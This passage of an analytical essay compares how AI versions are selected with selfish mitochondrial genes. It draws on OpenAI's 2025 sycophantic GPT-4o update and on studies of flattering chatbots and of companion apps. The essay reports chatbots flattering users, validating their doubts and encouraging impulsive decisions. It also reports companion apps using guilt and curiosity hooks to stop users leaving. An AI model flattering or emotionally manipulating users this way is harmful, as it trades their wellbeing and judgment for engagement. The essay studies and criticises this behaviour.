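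Tightly integrated humans and AI systems could have mostly shared interests or badly opposed ones, and we can't infer which from how tightly they are integrated.

### Which AI versions survive

A mitochondrial gene spreads according to how many seeds carry it, regardless of how much pollen the plant makes. For AI, the similar question is what determines which versions developers keep, offer to more people and build on. We can then ask whether a version does worse by that measure if it makes its users worse off.

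In an invented example, a company has two versions of an AI assistant that it sells for $20 a month. With version A, 90 per cent of subscribers renew each month. Version B flatters people and urges them to keep chatting, and 92 per cent renew. Version A's users average 70 on a 100-point wellbeing scale, while version B's average 67.

An average subscription lasts 10 months with A and 12.5 months with B, so the company earns $200 from each subscriber with A and $250 with B. If it chooses by renewals alone, it gives B to everyone. Wellbeing then has no weight in the decision, just as male fertility has no weight in selection on mtDNA.

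The company could also take wellbeing into account, treating one point of it as worth v percentage points of renewals. B's advantage over A is then 2 − 3v, so the company chooses B only if v is below two thirds. This works only if the company measures wellbeing properly. If it relies on ratings that users give straight after a chat, and flattery raises those ratings, giving them more weight makes the company more likely to choose B.

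Users can also select between the versions. Suppose the company offers both, and new subscribers choose between them in proportion to how many people already use each. Every month, a fraction e of B's renewing users realise that it is bad for them and switch to A. While B is rare, it spreads only if 0.92(1 − e) is above 0.90, so fewer than about 2.2 per cent of those users must switch each month.

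Users and the company can also select between versions at the same time. For example, the company might give every new subscriber the same version but let people switch. The table shows the share of subscribers who end up using B if new subscribers replace everyone who cancels.

| B's users who switch to A each month | New subscribers follow existing users | Company starts everyone on B | Company starts everyone on A |
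|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 54% | 92% | 0% |
| 3% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 52% | 0% |

Users can therefore get rid of B themselves if enough of them notice the harm and have an alternative. But the company's default can outweigh their choices. When everyone starts on B, about half of subscribers use B even if a tenth of its users abandon it every month. If the company withdraws A, unhappy users can only cancel, and in this example B's users cancel less often.

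Competition between companies doesn't settle the matter either. A rival could attract B's unhappy users by selling A, but it would earn $50 less from each subscriber, so it would have less to spend on finding new ones.

This problem comes from changes that raise renewals and lower wellbeing. Many other bad changes lower both. If a version kept crashing, for example, even a company that cared only about renewals would drop it.

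### What OpenAI selected for

One well-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

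*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose among the many candidate versions of ChatGPT its engineers had made. The company narrowed them to the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, then tested these on some users. The users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

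Once everyone had HH, many users complained about the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But the company went back only as far as the previous version, GG, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Sterility genes can persist for a similar reason when they share an RNA with a gene that the plant needs.

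In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Outside experts considered it safer, but some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it tracks return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful.

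This history is good evidence that return visits influenced which versions OpenAI kept. It doesn't show that return visits outweighed everything else, since the company also tested for safety and released a less flattering model. In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

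### What people like and what helps them

Experiments help explain why users' ratings can be a poor guide to what benefits them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Some got a chatbot that approved of what they had done, and others got one that disapproved.

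People who talked to the approving chatbot became more convinced that they were right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. The researchers called the other chatbot non-sycophantic, but they had instructed it to treat the user's actions as unjustified. The experiment therefore compares approval with blame, and a balanced chatbot might have produced different results.

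In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer. About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed simulated feelings and told users about itself as a friend might.

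In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having AI companions in future. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used these versions, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

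These versions didn't measurably improve or damage people's emotional or social health. They were therefore less harmful than version B in the invented example, and their main downside may have been that they took up time people could have spent on something better. Their appeal was also limited, because participants liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best.

Kirk and colleagues also had an AI model score 100 other models, released between 2023 and 2025, for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. We would expect this if companies selected models by first impressions, but the trend could have other causes.

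### Companion apps

Companies that sell AI companions have an especially direct reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbye messages to six such apps. Five responded to an average of 37 per cent of the messages with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, and it was also the only one that didn't sell premium extras. With only one app of this kind, we can't tell whether its purpose or its business model explains this.

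The researchers then tested the same tactics on 1,161 adults. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained much of this hook's effect, while more aggressive messages often made people angry enough to reply.

In a later experiment, these tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app. A company that selects versions by minutes of use would therefore tend to keep the tactics, while one that selects by renewals might drop them. Time spent may also be a poor measure of benefit. A study of ChatGPT users by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who used the chatbot for long periods each day tended to have worse outcomes, though the study couldn't establish that the chatbot was the cause.

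All these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of what companies have had reason to select for than of how the newest systems behave.

### The developer's interests and the AI's

In these cases, the conflict of interest is mainly between companies and their users. OpenAI earns more when people keep coming back. GPT-4o's flattery could spread whether or not the model had goals, just as a sterility gene can stop a plant from making pollen without having any.

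We can still say that an AI version has an evolutionary interest, in the sense used for genes, in whatever makes developers and users more likely to keep it, copy it and build on it. Flattery helped HH in small tests but hurt it after release. OpenAI's interest was different, because the company had no reason to keep HH if another version would bring in more users.

Evolutionary interests of this kind can exist without a company. If people freely copy and modify an AI model, the versions they most like to share will become more common, even if nobody profits from them.

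An AI system might also have goals, in the sense that it plans and acts to bring about a particular outcome. Those goals could conflict with people's even if the developer meant well. Mitochondrial genes have no goals, so we can't use them to estimate how likely this is, and none of these chatbot studies tested for it. This kind of conflict would also need a different remedy. Charging for completed tasks instead of monthly access might bring a company's interests closer to its users', but it wouldn't correct an AI system with harmful goals.

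### Design as well as selection

The warning from biology is weaker if developers aim at users' welfare and can measure it, because engineers make changes for a purpose, while mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. Developers can also look for harm before releasing a version, whereas selection can act on a harmful gene only once organisms carry it. A company that measured satisfaction over weeks might choose a different version from one that relied on first impressions, since people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment warmed to the less relationship-seeking versions over the month.

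But engineers can just as deliberately design for subscription renewals. A mitochondrial mutation that stops pollen production may take a long time to arise in a plant population, while a company can test many ways to keep people subscribed in a single month. Once the mutation arises, it can take dozens of generations to become common, while OpenAI rolled out HH in two days.

Such a fast, universal release can also make harm harder to detect, because the company can't compare its users with similar people who have a different version. Selection against selfish mtDNA likewise depends on differences between bodies.

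### Selection without offspring

Many AI systems, including today's large language models, don't reproduce. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares Lamarck's idea that parents pass on traits they acquire with the way developers retain improvements.

This difference weakens the warning considerably. The formulas for seeds and pollen don't apply to these systems, and mother's curse has no counterpart in a chatbot because chatbots aren't inherited through mothers. But selection can happen without offspring whenever someone chooses among versions and builds on the one they pick, as OpenAI did when it picked HH from many candidates. So although the biological mechanism doesn't carry over, we still need to know what determines the choice.

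Another difference is that mitochondria came from outside the cell, while people make AI. But the human origin of AI is little protection against conflict, which depends on how something spreads after it arises. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and several shellfish, tumours that began as one animal's own cells now spread from animal to animal as separate lineages, and they harm their hosts. A duplicated gene also begins inside an organism, but it usually causes no such conflict because it stays in the genome and passes to offspring with the other genes.

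### Reproduction, preference and welfare

Evolutionary interests differ from what people want and from what is good for them. This weakens the warning in one way, because opposed evolutionary interests needn't hurt anyone. Contraception reduces the transmission of a person's genes, but many people are better off with it. An AI system that gave good advice about contraception might work against its users' evolutionary interests while serving them well.

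The same gap strengthens the case against relying on a merger, because an AI system that helps people have children may still damage their health, friendships or freedom.

People's preferences are also an imperfect guide to their welfare, as the experiments on flattery suggest. But a developer that ignores preferences has to decide for other people what is good for them. Some users felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. They may have been better off without GPT-4o, but a company can't safely assume that for everyone.

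### Changing the rules

People can also change how they choose AI versions. This weakens the warning more than any other difference, because nothing in a plant can foresee a conflict and change how genes are inherited to prevent it. Similarly, according to a press release on Rainey and Hochberg's work, distributed by idw, the outcome is likely to depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

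In the invented example, a rule against releasing any version that lowers wellbeing would stop B, no matter how many people renewed. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI adopted a weaker rule, committing to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even if tests with users look good. Lawmakers could go further by requiring companies to measure users' wellbeing over several months.

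But the people who can change the rules may benefit from the existing ones, or worry that competitors won't follow. Users' dependence on a system also makes it harder to change. After some users complained about GPT-5, OpenAI let people choose a friendlier personality. If people relied on an AI system for their work, memory and closest relationships, withdrawing it could hurt them even if they knew it was also harming them. So the tight integration that is supposed to guarantee shared interests could make conflicts of interest harder to correct.

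### Oversight and restorer genes

On the Sunday after releasing HH, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery without changing the model, much as restorer genes leave the sterility gene in place. The next day, OpenAI began replacing HH with the earlier version, which is more like removing the gene.

The comparison is useful because a correction has to keep working for as long as the source of the problem remains. If a corrected behaviour would still bring an AI company more users, later versions of its system may also develop it, perhaps in a form that existing tests don't catch, much as an existing nuclear restorer gene can fail to suppress a new mitochondrial sterility gene.

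The comparison fails on how corrections spread. A restorer gene becomes common because plants that carry it leave more copies of it, but a safety test that protects users still needs someone to pay for it and act on the result, sometimes at a commercial cost. OpenAI's testers had doubts about HH, but the people who decided on the release gave more weight to the user tests.

Unlike a restorer gene, people who oversee an AI system can also test for a problem before it happens, and they can remove its cause instead of only suppressing its effect.

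Nuclear genes benefit directly from restoring pollen. The closest counterpart would be an overseer that loses something when an AI system harms its users, such as an insurer that had to pay for the damage. Lawsuits can give the developer a similar incentive. By November 2025, OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits.
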